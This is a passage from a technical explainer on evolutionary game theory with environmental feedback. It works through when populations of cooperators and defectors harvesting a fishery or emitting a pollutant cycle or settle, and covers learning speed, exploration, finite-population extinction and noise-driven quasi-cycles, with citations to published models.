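Integration gives ln(1 − x) = C − [5n + 2 ln(1 − n)]/ε, where C is a constant. The defectors therefore return to their share at the start of the phase when 5n + 2 ln(1 − n) returns to its starting value. While nearly everyone defects, ln x changes at the rate 1 − 2n and dn/dt = −εn. The same steps show that ln n − 2n must be equal at the start and end of that phase.

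### The size and length of a round

Each phase starts at the environment state where the other ended, so a repeating cycle needs two values of n that satisfy both conditions. These are n = 0.2835 and n = 0.8059, since 5n + 2 ln(1 − n) is 0.751 and ln n − 2n is −1.828 at both. The environment swings between these two values, a range more than five times as wide as the band from 0.5 to 0.6.

According to its equation, the environment takes ln(0.7165/0.1941)/ε, or 1.31/ε, to rise from 0.28 to 0.81 and ln(0.8059/0.2835)/ε, or 1.04/ε, to fall back. A full cycle therefore lasts about 2.35/ε, and cooperation prevails for 56% of it. A jump from 1% to 99% cooperators, or back, takes only about 12 units of strategy time. At ε = 0.001, a cycle lasts about 2,350 units, and the two jumps together take up about 1% of it.

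These figures are limits for small ε, but they are close even at moderate speeds. Solving the two equations numerically at ε = 0.025 gives a swing from 0.32 to 0.78 and a period of about 88 units, compared with 94 from the formula.

Once people learn fast enough, the length of a cycle in years depends on the environment's response time, 1/ε, and not on how fast they learn. If a pollutant closes 63% of the gap to its steady level in ten years, a cycle takes about 23.5 years, compared with about 17 at the critical learning speed. Faster learning makes the jumps quicker and the rarer strategy even rarer.

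The same method works for the fishery in the first section. The thresholds found with the environment held fixed depend only on payoffs, so the payoffs of the worked example give the same thresholds, which correspond to stocks of 500 and 560 tonnes. The delays differ because the fish respond at a different rate, and the stock swings between about 385 and 695 tonnes over roughly four and a half years.

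The cycle needs self-reinforcement as well as delay. Self-reinforcement creates a band in which both pure populations are stable, and this band keeps the cycle from shrinking to nothing. With the first section's payoffs (δ_L = 2 instead of 3), both thresholds are 0.5, so there is no band. In the pollutant version, the two balance conditions then hold only when n = 0.5 at both ends, so each swing is smaller than the last.

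### Proof that the cycle exists and attracts

The previous section relied on simulation to show that the oscillations below ε_c are stable limit cycles. For sufficiently small ε, there is a proof. Hsu and Ruan (2019), in *Relaxation Oscillations and the Entry-Exit Function in Multi-Dimensional Slow-Fast Systems*, give conditions under which a true periodic path exists near a loop assembled from fast and slow pieces. To test stability, one starts a phase at a slightly different environment state and works out how far off the population is after a full round. The cycle is stable if the deviation shrinks and unstable if it grows.

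In the worked example, a small deviation from the final cycle shrinks to about 21% of its size in one round. A large one also shrinks quickly. If cooperation takes over exactly at n = 0.5, with no delay, the next phases end at 0.69, 0.35, 0.78, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.29, so the population is almost on the final cycle after three rounds.

Cycles in models of this kind are not always stable. Hsu and Ruan apply the same theorem to a predator that rapidly evolves its preference between two kinds of prey, and find that periodic paths exist but nearby paths move away from them. They also confirm that stable cycles exist in a model where the prey evolves quickly and the predator does not.

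### Exploration removes most of the delay

Models of fast learning often assume that behaviour adjusts instantly to the environment. In the worked example, this assumption would put the jumps at 0.5 and 0.6 and make the period nearly six times too short. Della Marca, d'Onofrio and colleagues (2023), in *A geometric analysis of the impact of large but finite switching rates*, found a similar failure in a model of childhood vaccination, in which parents copy each other's decisions and react to the number of new infections. Once nearly all parents favour vaccination, refusal takes time to regrow, and the assumption ignores this delay.

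The model includes a public health campaign that persuades hesitant parents to vaccinate at a steady rate, regardless of what other parents do. The campaign does not shorten this delay because it never replaces the refusers who have disappeared. The delay would shorten only if something kept supplying the strategy that has become rare.

Exploration does this. If a fraction μ of players per unit of time switch strategy regardless of payoff, the strategy equation becomes:

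dx/dt = x(1 − x)g + μ(1 − 2x)

While nearly everyone defects, the share of cooperators now settles near μ/(2n − 1) instead of falling exponentially. If one player in 10,000 explores per unit of time, the share at n = 0.7 is one cooperator per 4,000 players. As soon as n drops below 0.5, there are enough cooperators to copy, and cooperation spreads.

In the limit of very fast learning and rare exploration, the jumps occur at 0.5 and 0.6. The period is then [ln(0.5/0.4) + ln(0.6/0.5)]/ε, or about 0.41/ε, and cooperation still takes up about 55% of it.

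| Environment | Exploration | Range of n | Length of a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollutant | none | 0.28 to 0.81 | 2.35/ε |
| Pollutant | rare | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.41/ε |
| Fish stock | none | 0.31 to 0.83 | 4.45/ε |
| Fish stock | rare | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.77/ε |

Whether exploration counts as "rare" here depends on the learning speed. With fewer explorers, a strategy takes longer to regrow, and the environment drifts in the meantime. At ε = 0.001, with one explorer in 10,000, the jumps come at roughly 0.46 and 0.63 and a cycle lasts about 700 time units. That is longer than the limiting value of 410 but far shorter than the 2,350 without exploration. So in a real population, the size and length of such cycles may depend more on how often people experiment than on how fast they learn.

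Frequent exploration stops the cycle. In the worked example, the steady mix is stable at every learning speed once μ exceeds about 0.034, because random switching then removes an excess of cooperators faster than self-reinforcement builds it up. *Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2022) proves a comparable result for the environment of Weitz and colleagues. When the incentives to follow outweigh the incentives to lead in the product condition, exploration produces stable limit cycles over a wide range of rates. The cycles stay away from the extremes unless exploration is very rare, and they disappear above a certain exploration rate.

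### When very fast learning ends the cycle

Holding the environment fixed also shows when faster learning leads to something other than a cycle. Tilman and colleagues simulate a game in which a lone defector loses by leading a gold rush (Δ_L = −1/8), while the other three incentives are positive (Δ_H = 4, δ_L = 1 and δ_H = 2). The steady mix is at x = n = 0.41 and, by the formula for ε_c, loses stability at about 0.26. At intermediate speeds, the simulated population either cycles or becomes fully cooperative, depending on where it starts. When the environment is slower still, every mixed population ends up cooperating.

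Holding the environment fixed shows why. In a population of cooperators, the advantage of cooperating is 1 − 0.875n, which is positive for every n, so cooperation is stable in every environment. Defection is stable only when n is above 1/3. A population of defectors degrades the environment until n falls below 1/3, then jumps to cooperation and stays there. Cooperation is also stable in every environment for the payoffs at which Gong and Cao found two cycles around the steady mix, so those cycles, which exist near the critical speed, must disappear when learning is fast enough. If leading the environmental movement lowers a player's payoff (δ_H < 0), everyone can end up defecting instead.

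The vaccination model of Della Marca and colleagues also lacks self-reinforcement. Parents in it worry more about side effects as more children are vaccinated, so vaccination becomes less attractive as it spreads. At a fixed infection rate, uptake settles at a single level, and if that level is below 100%, there is no second state to jump to. Della Marca and colleagues prove that the equilibrium in which the disease persists is either stable at every switching speed or unstable only between two speeds, k₁ and k₂. Above k₂, parents follow the infection rate so closely that oscillations near the equilibrium die out. The instability between k₁ and k₂ comes from the disease, which has two changing quantities of its own, the susceptible and infected populations.

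### How long a "perpetual" cycle lasts

In the equations, a strategy can recover from any positive share, however small. In a real population, the smallest positive share is one player, and a strategy that nobody uses cannot be copied. *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) models a finite population in which players only imitate, and notes that it always ends up all cooperators or all defectors, whatever the starting mix. How soon this happens depends on how rare the losing strategy becomes in each cycle.

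In the worked example, the losing strategy becomes extremely rare. Apart from a constant factor, the share of defectors falls to e^(−0.417/ε) during the cooperative phase, and the share of cooperators falls to e^(−0.134/ε) during the defecting phase. At ε = 0.025, the lowest share of defectors is already about one in a million. At ε = 0.01, it is below one in 10¹⁶, while the lowest share of cooperators is about one in a million. Defectors get rarer because their payoff disadvantage is larger. They earn about 1.6 less than cooperators early in the cooperative phase, while cooperators never earn more than about 0.6 less than defectors in the defecting phase.

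Without exploration, a population of a million would therefore probably lose its defectors in the first few rounds if ε were much below 0.025. With a billion players, that figure would fall only to about 0.018, so even at that size, long-lasting cycles without exploration need a learning speed within about a factor of four of the critical one. After the last defector disappears, everyone cooperates and the environment approaches its best state. A single defector would then earn 2 more than everyone else, but there is no defector to imitate.

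Ecologists know this problem from predator-prey cycles. *Estimates of size of cycle in a predator-prey system II* (2023) finds that when the environment can support many prey, both populations are very small for a long part of each cycle, which makes chance extinction likely. It adds that real predators may survive such periods by eating something else. Smith and Meerson (2015), in *Extinction of oscillating populations*, simulated foxes and rabbits one birth and one death at a time. In one run at a small population scale, the rabbits died out after about 137 average fox lifetimes, and the foxes followed within about five more. In another run with the same parameters, the foxes died out and the rabbits survived.

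Smith and Meerson also show that, for a fixed cycle, the chance of extinction per unit of time shrinks exponentially with population size. A cycle can therefore last a very long time if the population is large enough to keep many individuals of each type at the low point. In the fast-learning cycle, however, the required size grows exponentially as ε falls, so with faster learning it soon exceeds any realistic population.

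With exploration, the loss of a strategy is only temporary. If one in 10,000 players explores per unit of time, a population of a million produces about 100 random switches in each unit, so a missing strategy reappears almost at once. *Fixation in finite populations evolving in fluctuating environments* (2014) points out that deterministic equations miss both the permanent loss of a strategy when there is no mutation and the settled long-run distribution of states when there is. A little exploration therefore lets the fast-learning cycle continue indefinitely, but makes it smaller and quicker.

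## Cases in which speed does not decide the outcome

The critical speed ratio rests on three premises: neither pure population is stable, cooperation is self-reinforcing at the steady mix, and the environment corrects itself. Each premise fails in some published model. Depending on which one fails, the population may cycle however slowly it learns, never cycle, or stop cycling and settle on a single strategy once it learns fast enough.

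### An environment with no level to return to

The fish stock of the earlier sections moves toward a level that depends on how hard the boats fish. Weitz and colleagues use a resource that has no such level. Cooperators restore it and defectors degrade it:

dn/dt = εn(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)]

Here θ is the rate at which cooperators restore the resource divided by the rate at which defectors degrade it, and the factor n(1 − n) keeps n between 0 and 1. Between those limits, the resource stays constant only when the fraction of cooperators, x, equals 1/(1 + θ). If θ = 2, this threshold is one third, so the resource improves toward its best state if cooperators stay at 34% and declines toward its worst if they stay at 33%.

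The environment's own entry in the Jacobian matrix is the derivative of this expression with respect to n:

ε(1 − 2n)[θx − (1 − x)]

At the steady mix the last bracket is zero, so the resource's diagonal entry is also zero, and a slightly richer resource has no tendency to fall back. The trace therefore contains only the strategy term, x(1 − x)∂g/∂x, and does not depend on the speed ratio. The determinant does depend on ε, but it is positive at every speed as long as a richer environment makes defection more attractive. Stability then depends only on self-reinforcement, so the steady mix is stable under the familiar condition Δ_H·δ_L > Δ_L·δ_H.

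Weitz and colleagues simulated one game on each side of this condition, with θ = 2:

| Δ_L | Δ_H | δ_L | δ_H | Δ_H·δ_L | Δ_L·δ_H | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 | growing oscillations |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 2.85 | steady mix |

Both games were run at five speed ratios from 0.1 to 10. In the first game, the resource keeps returning to near-ruin, a pattern called an oscillating tragedy of the commons. In both games, the speed changed the path to the outcome but not the outcome itself. This result assumes the replicator equation, and a later section covers non-linear copying rules.

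When the two products are equal, the population circles forever on a closed loop whose size depends on where it started. The payoffs of the first section's fishery meet this condition, so the fishers never settle with this resource, although they always did with a self-correcting stock. Speed still affects the shape of the loops. *Game-environment feedback dynamics for voluntary prisoner's dilemma games* (2021), which adds a third strategy, finds lasting oscillations only when one strategy is absent and the model reduces to that of Weitz and colleagues. There, the speed ratio changes the period and size of the loop but not its centre. For small loops with the fishery's payoffs and θ = 1, the environment swings about 0.82√ε times as widely as the share of cooperators, a ratio that increases as the environment gets faster.

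Vahmian and Paarporn (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games*, interpret the payoffs in the poor state as a policy, such as a subsidy for electric vehicles. Suppose a government can set δ_L, the incentive to follow an environmental movement, and the other values are those of the oscillating example. Their conditions then imply that the resource settles at a positive level if δ_L is between −0.5 and 0.5. Above 0.5 the oscillating tragedy begins, so a large reward for conserving when others already conserve is harmful here. Below −0.5 the resource collapses. At δ_L = −1, a fifth of the population continues to cooperate, but restoring the resource requires a third.

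The resource also collapses if players have no incentive to lead an environmental movement (δ_H < 0), even when they have an incentive to follow one. Weitz and colleagues found in simulations that this happens from every mixed starting point. Cooperators restore a poor resource, which creates an incentive to defect. Defectors then deplete it to a state in which no lone cooperator can gain.

### Why each round takes longer

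The oscillations keep growing, and Weitz and colleagues prove that they approach a heteroclinic cycle, a loop through the four extreme states. In a poor environment full of defectors, cooperators take over, the environment recovers, defectors take over again, and the environment declines.

Near each extreme state, one quantity shrinks while another grows, and the population leaves when the growing one becomes large. With the incentives of the oscillating example, θ = 2 and ε = 1, suppose the population consists mostly of defectors in a poor environment for 10 units of time. The environment shrinks at rate 1 during that time, to about e⁻¹⁰. Once cooperators have taken over, it recovers at rate 2, which takes 5 units. During those 5 units the defectors decline at rate 1.5, and they then need 15 units to grow back at rate 0.5. In those 15 units the environment comes very close to its best state,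 so it takes 30 units to move away again. By then cooperators have become so rare that they need 30 units, instead of 10, to recover.

| Population | Environment | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defectors | poor | 10 | 30 |
| Cooperators | poor | 5 | 15 |
| Cooperators | rich | 15 | 45 |
| Defectors | rich | 30 | 90 |

Repeating the calculation with symbols shows that every stay lengthens by the same factor from one round to the next:

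Δ_H·δ_L / (Δ_L·δ_H)

In the example this is 3. Both ε and θ cancel, because the environment approaches the extremes and leaves them at rates proportional to ε. The resource differs in this from the pollutant of the previous section, whose level began to fall at full speed as soon as defectors took over. Here the environment takes longer to leave an extreme state the closer it has come to it.

No real system could follow this pattern for long. By the end of the 15 units among cooperators in a rich environment, the resource is within about one part in ten trillion of its maximum, so a tiny outside disturbance would cut the next stay short. In a population of a million without exploration, defectors would probably die out in the second round, when their share falls to about e⁻²²·⁵. The tragedy would then end by chance, with everyone cooperating on a rich resource.

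Exploration has a more regular effect, because it can turn the heteroclinic cycle into the limit cycle that Gong and colleagues found. If a fraction μ of players switches at random per unit of time, the trace becomes x(1 − x)∂g/∂x − 2μ when θ = 1, and the environment still contributes nothing to it. With the incentives of the oscillating example, the steady mix is stable if μ is above 0.025, whatever the speed of the environment. However, μ is measured per unit of strategy time, so if people experiment equally often per year but copy one another faster, μ falls and a steady population can begin to cycle. In this model, stability depends on the speed of learning relative to the rate of experimenting, not relative to the speed of the environment.

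### When tipping points differ

Tilman and colleagues explain why their model has a critical speed and that of Weitz and colleagues has none. Imagine that the environment consists of many parts, such as individual fish that either hide or stay active depending on how their predators feed. Each fish changes its state when the share of cooperators passes a certain tipping point. If all the fish have the same tipping point, the result is the resource of Weitz and colleagues. If the tipping points are spread evenly over a range of width a around one half, the environment follows:

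dn/dt = εn(1 − n)(x − an + a/2 − 1/2)

The term −an is a form of self-correction, since a larger n slows any further increase. The environment's entry in the Jacobian matrix is now −εa·n(1 − n) instead of zero, which brings back a critical speed ratio:

ε_c = x(1 − x) ∂g/∂x / [a·n(1 − n)]

(One line of the supplement prints the corresponding inequality the wrong way round, but the general formula before it is correct.) For the four incentives of the worked example (Δ_L = 2, Δ_H = 1, δ_L = 3, δ_H = 1), the formula gives:

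| Width of the range, a | ε_c |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 |
| 0.01 | 29 |
| 0 | none: unstable at every speed |

Tilman and colleagues simulated a = 0.3. The population settled when ε = 2 and cycled when ε = 0.5, values on either side of the calculated threshold. Tipping points that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 gave the same two outcomes. As the tipping points move closer together, the environment has to respond faster to keep the steady mix stable, and when they coincide no speed is fast enough. The independence from speed that Weitz and colleagues found is therefore a limiting case.

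Spreading the tipping points also changes the cycle. At a = 0.3, the environment approaches its extremes at a rate of 0.35ε but leaves them at 0.65ε. When the tipping points coincide, these incentives lengthen the population's stays near the extremes by a factor of 1.5 each time. Spreading the tipping points multiplies this factor by [(1 − a)/(1 + a)]², which reduces it to 0.43 at a = 0.3. The stays therefore shorten, paths near the extremes move inward, and the cycle is an ordinary limit cycle.

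If a is below about 0.1, the factor stays above 1, and paths that start near the extremes are drawn toward them at every speed. A fast environment can then keep a population at the steady mix only if the population starts nearby.

### Harvesting a common stock

The simplest model of common-pool harvesting never cycles, however fast fishers learn. Cycles seem natural in a shared fishery because a collapse in the stock could lead boats to cut back until the stock recovers and heavy fishing pays again.

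In this model, a boat with effort e earns pqme − we, where m is the stock, p the price of fish, q the catch per unit of effort and stock, and w the cost of effort. Cooperators use the lower effort e_L and defectors the higher effort e_H. The payoff advantage of cooperating is then:

g = (e_H − e_L)(w − pqm)

Other boats affect a skipper only through the stock they leave behind, so the payoff difference between the strategies does not depend on the share of cooperators, x. The incentive to lead a change of strategy therefore equals the incentive to follow one, in both rich and poor environments (Δ_L = Δ_H and δ_L = δ_H). This makes the strategy term in the trace of the Jacobian zero. The environment's term is negative, and the steady mix is stable at every learning speed.

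The Bendixson–Dulac test also rules out cycles farther from the mix, because every patch of neighbouring states, weighted by 1/[x(1 − x)m], shrinks at every speed ratio. The final share of careful boats depends on the stock at which fishing breaks even, w/(pq). In the first section's fishery, a wholly careful fleet left 800 tonnes and a wholly greedy one 200. If fishing breaks even at 500 tonnes, half the boats end up careful. If it breaks even below 200 tonnes, everyone fishes hard, and above 800 everyone holds back.

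The two products of incentives are exactly equal in this model, so a small extra reward for following makes cycles possible. With such a small reward, only extremely fast learners would cycle, because ε_c grows from zero in proportion to the self-reinforcement.

Tilman and colleagues tested two realistic additions. In one, the price of fish falls as the total catch rises. All boats sell at the same price, so when more of them fish carefully, the catch shrinks, the price rises and fishing hard becomes more attractive. Careful fishing therefore limits its own spread, which makes the strategy term negative and keeps the trace negative at every speed. Market pricing can still create several stable states. When catches are very large, extra fish lower the price so much that having more fish in the sea reduces a boat's revenue. A gradual change in how strongly the price responds to the catch can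 then cause a sudden shift that is hard to reverse. Tilman and colleagues show eight patterns of behaviour in this model, none of them a cycle.

The other addition makes each way of fishing more efficient as it spreads, for example because crews that fish alike tell each other where the fish are, or because the skills they need become easier to hire. The catch per unit of effort rises to q(1 + α_L·x) for careful boats and q(1 + α_H(1 − x)) for greedy ones. The derivative of the payoff advantage is now pqm(e_L·α_L + e_H·α_H), which is positive, so careful fishing pays better the more others fish carefully. In the simulated example, the gains are modest, at most 22% for careful boats and 5% for greedy ones. The critical speed ratio is about 1.5, and the simulated fishery cycles at ε = 1.3. Tilman and colleagues note that ostracism has the same effect, since it also penalises whichever strategy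 is rare.

With efficiency gains, faster stock growth does not always stabilise the mix of careful and greedy boats. A faster-growing stock responds faster, which should stabilise the mix, but growth also changes the proportions. When the stock grows slowly, careful fishing dominates and there are few greedy boats to copy. In the simulations, as the growth rate rose from 0.25 to 0.46, the fishery went from settling to cycling and back to settling.

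### When one pure population is stable

In the previous section, very fast learners all ended up cooperating in Tilman and colleagues' game with Δ_L = −1/8, δ_L = 1, Δ_H = 4 and δ_H = 2, because full cooperation is stable there. What happens at slower learning speeds follows from the payoff advantage:

g = 2 − x − 6n + 5.125xn

On the line n = x, g is zero at the steady mix, x = 0.41, and again at x = 0.96. At the steady mix, ∂g/∂x is 1.09, which gives the critical speed ratio of 0.26. The point at 0.96 is a saddle, which means that paths approach it from some directions and move away from it in others. The paths that lead into the saddle separate populations that end up all cooperators from those that do not.

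Above ε = 0.26, a population either settles at the mix or goes to full cooperation, depending on where it starts. Below that value, a limit cycle replaces the mix, and the cycle also disappears if the environment is slow enough. In such models, a cycle typically disappears by widening until it touches the saddle. A swing toward cooperation then carries the population past the saddle, and the population does not return.

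The critical speed ratio correctly marks where the steady mix becomes unstable, but it does not determine what replaces the mix. The mirror-image game, with Δ_L = 2, Δ_H = 1, δ_L = 4 and δ_H = −1/8, has the same critical speed ratio but the opposite outcome. In this game, very fast learners all become defectors in a degraded environment, although the two games look much alike near their steady mixes.

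### A faster environment with wider swings

In *Nonlinear Public Goods Game in Dynamical Environments*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that speeding up the environment makes its oscillation wider, which seems to contradict the speed argument. Their players meet in groups of five. Each cooperator contributes 1 to a common pool, which is multiplied by a factor r and shared equally among all five players. In a "synergistic" game, each further contribution is worth more than the last, by a factor of 1 + δ, and in a "discounting" game it is worth less, by a factor of 1 − δ.

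The environment state is the probability p of playing the discounting game. It follows the equation of Weitz and colleagues with p in place of n, so it rises when enough players cooperate, falls when too few do, and does not correct itself.

The condition that Jiang and colleagues derive for cycles depends on r, δ, θ and the group size, but not on the speed ratio ε. With δ = 0.5 and θ = 0.5, the population cycles if r is between 5 and about 9.5. Raising θ to 1 lowers the upper limit to about 7.2. Consistent with these limits, in their simulations at r = 8 the population cycles when θ = 0.5 and settles when θ = 1, at speed ratios of 0.3, 1 and 5.

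At r = 8, each contribution to the pool returns at least 1.6 to the contributor when nobody else cooperates. A lone cooperator therefore always gains, so the population cannot get stuck near full defection. It approaches a limit cycle, whereas in the model of Weitz and colleagues each cycle is longer than the last.

As ε rises from 0.3 to 5 in the cycling case, the environment p swings more widely, while the range of x hardly changes. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to inertia, which confines a slow environment to a narrow range. Freezing the environment, as in the previous section, gives the limits of that range. Cooperation takes over when p falls below about 0.85. The environment then begins to rise, and after a delay the players switch back to defection at about 0.92. A very slow environment therefore moves only between these two values, while a faster one moves farther because the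 players take time to respond.

In a self-correcting environment, extra speed also brings the correction sooner, which shrinks the overshoot. In this model, the share of cooperators, x, determines only the direction and rate of change in the environment, p. However fast the environment moves, it peaks when x has fallen back to 1/(1 + θ), roughly a quarter of a cycle after cooperation peaks. Speeding up the environment makes it move farther but barely changes the delay as a fraction of a cycle.

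### Cycles driven from outside

The cycles described so far come from the players and their environment, but fluctuations outside the population can also make it swing. *Nonlinear eco-evolutionary games with global environmental fluctuations and local environmental feedbacks* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines the two sources. Groups of four play a public goods game in which cooperators receive a larger return than defectors. The cooperators' return is the local environment, which rises when cooperators earn little in total compared with defectors and falls when they earn a lot. The outside conditions determine whether additional contributions are worth more or less than earlier ones.

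If the outside conditions are constant, the model never cycles. As in the speed argument, the steady mix is stable only if the local environment responds faster than a critical speed, but a slower environment leads to takeover by one strategy, because a population of defectors is always stable. With one set of payoffs, the critical speed ratio is 0.29 when extra contributions lose value, 0.44 when they keep it and 1.06 when they gain it.

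A loop appears when outside conditions switch between good and bad at regular intervals. In one example, the steady state has 50% cooperators under both conditions, but the cooperators' return is 1.87 in good times and 2.92 in bad times. After every switch, the population moves from one steady state toward the other. Each state lies in the other's basin of attraction, so the loop repeats with the same period as the switching.

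This loop survives only if the local environment is fast, which is the opposite of what the speed argument requires for a cycle. In another example, the critical ratio is 1.45 in bad times and 2.86 in good times. At ε = 1, one strategy always takes over. At ε = 2.5, the mix is unstable in good times, and the simulated loop survives only if conditions switch often enough to bring the population back before it escapes. At ε = 6, there is a loop at every switching speed that Jiang and colleagues tried. A population that cycles therefore doesn't necessarily learn fast compared with its environment.

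Periodic changes imposed from outside can also produce cycles, without any feedback from the players. *Cooperate or Not Cooperate in Predictable but Periodically Varying Situations?* (Babajanyan, Lin and Cheong, 2020) studies a prisoner's dilemma between two populations whose payoffs vary periodically around a constant average. Under certain conditions, cooperators persist in both populations, and their shares follow stable cycles.

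Jiang and colleagues also tested switching controlled by the share of cooperators, with good conditions below a threshold and bad conditions above it. The loop then disappears, and the population can settle at a steady mix. This mix has the same share of cooperators in good and bad conditions, so it always lies on one side of the threshold. Once the population is close to it, conditions stop switching.

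## How random fluctuations keep a stable mix oscillating

The equations so far treat the share of cooperators as a smooth quantity, which is exact only for an infinitely large population. In a fleet of 1,000 boats, skippers change strategy one at a time, and who copies whom is partly random. Above the critical speed ratio ε_c, the steady mix remains stable, but these random changes may keep the population from ever settling at it. In the worked example with ε_c = 0.065, a population of 1,000 at ε = 0.1 keeps oscillating by about six percentage points around the steady mix, and each cycle takes about 22 units of strategy time. These oscillations are the quasi-cycles described in the first section.

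### How a damped oscillation keeps going

Suppose that, at ε = 0.1, chance produces a few too many cooperators. The environment corrects the excess late, so the population overshoots and circles the steady mix. Each swing is about 69% as large as the one before, so about a tenth of the original disturbance is left after six swings.

Random fluctuations keep disturbing the mix in a finite population. A fluctuation that raises the share of cooperators enlarges the swing if the share is already rising and shrinks it if the share is falling. On average, fluctuations add to the squared size of the swing at a constant rate, while damping removes a fixed fraction of that squared size per unit of time. The swings therefore settle at a typical size where the gain and loss balance.

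The oscillation has a recognisable period even though the random pushes that drive it have none. The pushes are white noise, meaning they contain slow and fast variations in equal measure. The environment has time to correct the slow variations, and the fast ones cancel before they have moved the population far. Variations close to the population's own rhythm add up. McKane and Newman, in *Predator-prey cycles from resonant amplification of demographic stochasticity*, compare this with a damped mechanical oscillator. Someone pushing a child on a swing has to match the swing's rhythm, but white noise always contains the right rhythm.

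Simulations of predators and prey, in a system with room for 3,200 individuals, used a model whose deterministic equations always settle to a steady state. Single runs showed large, persistent cycles. The average of 500 runs settled as the equations predict, because the peaks and troughs of different runs came at different times and cancelled out. An average over many fishing villages could hide cycles in the same way.

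The noise can also come from players seeing only a limited number of each other's moves. Galla (2009), in *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning*, found sustained oscillations of this kind between two such players. A later section covers this case.

### Noise from a finite number of players

Demographic noise is the randomness that arises because a population consists of separate individuals who change one at a time. Its size depends on how they change. In *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005) calculated its size for pairwise imitation. Players copy one another much as in Fontanari's rule, but the chance of switching is one half when the payoffs are equal, higher if the other player earned more and lower if they earned less.

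In the steady mix both strategies earn the same, yet players go on switching. With 58% cooperators among 1,000 players, about 244 switches occur in the time it takes each player to get one chance to update on average. Roughly half go each way, but not exactly half. The net change has a standard deviation of √244, or about 16 players. As a share of the population, the noise variance per unit of time is:

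v = x(1 − x)/N

With 1,000 players this is 0.000244. The calculation below applies it to the worked example and assumes that the environment has no random fluctuations of its own. That assumption is reasonable for a pollutant made of very many molecules but less so for a small fish stock. The common-pool model from the first section also includes random changes in the resource.

### The linear noise approximation

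Physicists find the size of the swings with Nico van Kampen's system-size expansion. They write the share of cooperators as its steady value plus a random part divided by √N, then sort the terms of the exact random process by powers of 1/√N. The largest terms give the replicator equation. The next largest show that the random part evolves according to the Jacobian matrix from the earlier sections, with constant white noise added. Dropping all smaller terms gives the linear noise approximation.

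For the worked example, where only the strategies are noisy, the result is:

variance of x = v × (determinant + J₂₂²) / (2 × |trace| × determinant)

J₂₂, the environment's own entry in the Jacobian, is −ε here. At ε = 1, the trace is −0.935 and the determinant is 0.845, so the variance of the mix is 0.000285 and its typical swing, the square root of the variance, is 1.7 percentage points. At ε = 0.1, the trace is −0.035 and the typical swing is 6.3 points, while the environment varies by about 2 points.

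| Speed ratio ε | Size of each swing relative to the last, without noise | Typical swing in x, N = 1,000 | Typical swing in x, N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.7 points | 0.17 points |
| 0.3 | 22% | 2.7 points | 0.27 points |
| 0.1 | 69% | 6.3 points | 0.63 points |
| 0.07 | 94% | 17 points | 1.7 points |
| 0.066 | 99% | 46 points | 4.6 points |

For comparison, if 1,000 players each chose at random with a 58% chance of cooperating, the share of cooperators would vary by 1.6 points. At ε = 1 the share varies only slightly more than that. At ε = 0.1 it varies four times as much, because the damping is so weak that many past pushes still affect the current swing.

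The swings shrink as 1/√N, so a population must be a hundred times larger to make them a tenth as wide. In small groups they can eliminate a strategy. With 100 players at ε = 0.1, the formula gives swings of 20 points. An upswing in cooperation of little more than twice that would remove the last defector, and imitation alone cannot bring defectors back.

These figures assume that each player updates once per unit of strategy time, which is too few under the update rule of Traulsen and colleagues. Under that rule, the speed of the replicator equation is the strength of selection, which is at most 1, divided by the largest possible payoff gap. That gap is 3 in the worked example, so each player updates at least three times per unit of strategy time. The noise variance is then at least three times as large and the swings are at least 1.7 times as wide, which makes them at least about 2.9 points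 at ε = 1 and 11 points at ε = 0.1.

The effect of faster learning on the noise therefore depends on what makes learning faster. If people compare themselves with others twice as often, ε halves but the noise per unit of strategy time stays the same, because chance switches also happen twice as often. If they respond twice as strongly to a given payoff gap, both ε and the noise per unit of strategy time halve.

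### Which speeds give a visible rhythm

A population can spiral back to the steady mix without showing a visible quasi-cycle. A quasi-cycle appears as a peak away from zero frequency in the power spectrum, which shows how much of the variation in a record belongs to each frequency. In the linear noise approximation, the spectrum of the worked example has such a peak only when ε is below about 2.2, although the population spirals for every ε up to 3.5. Between these values, the damping is so strong that noise produces irregular wandering.

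The spectrum's peak is only twice as high as its value at zero frequency when ε = 1, but nearly 700 times as high when ε = 0.1. For the pollutant with a ten-year response time used earlier, one unit of strategy time at ε = 0.1 is one year, so the quasi-cycle has a period of about 22 years.

In *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010) found a similar peak in a repeated prisoner's dilemma without a changing environment. The population contains unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and players of tit-for-tat, who cooperate first and then copy the opponent's last move. The three shares sum to one, so two of them vary independently, which is enough for a spiral. With 12,000 players and a 1% mutation rate to each of the other strategies, the predicted spectrum agreed almost perfectly with about 10,000 simulated runs and peaked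 at a period of roughly 125 time units. Bladon and colleagues estimate that, for some parameters, the swings remain comparable to the strategies' average shares in populations of up to about 10,000. An observer who watches for much less than a period could then wrongly conclude that cooperation has won.

### Why the approximation fails near the critical speed

As ε falls toward ε_c, the trace goes to zero and the predicted variance grows without bound. The prediction in the last row of the table is impossible, because a typical swing of 46 points around a mix of 58% would often take the population past full cooperation.

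The linear formula fails because linear equations are accurate only for small disturbances. Nonlinear terms limit larger ones. Below ε_c, these terms stop the outward spiral and set the size of the limit cycle, and above ε_c they also restrain the noisy swings. In the worked example with 1,000 players, including the leading nonlinear term gives a swing of about 13 points at ε = 0.07, compared with 17 from the linear formula. At the threshold, it gives 17 points instead of infinity. The swing there shrinks only as the fourth root of N, so a population a hundred times larger still swings by more than 5 points.

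Aleandri and Dai Pra (2024), in *Long time fluctuations at critical parameter of Hopf's bifurcation*, analyze the threshold case mathematically for weak noise. They separate the motion into a fast rotation and a slow change in the size of the oscillations, then average over the rotation. The resulting equation for the size has the same form across a class of systems. *Self-tuning to the Hopf bifurcation in fluctuating systems* describes fluctuations near the threshold as amplified, slow and non-Gaussian, meaning they no longer follow a bell curve.

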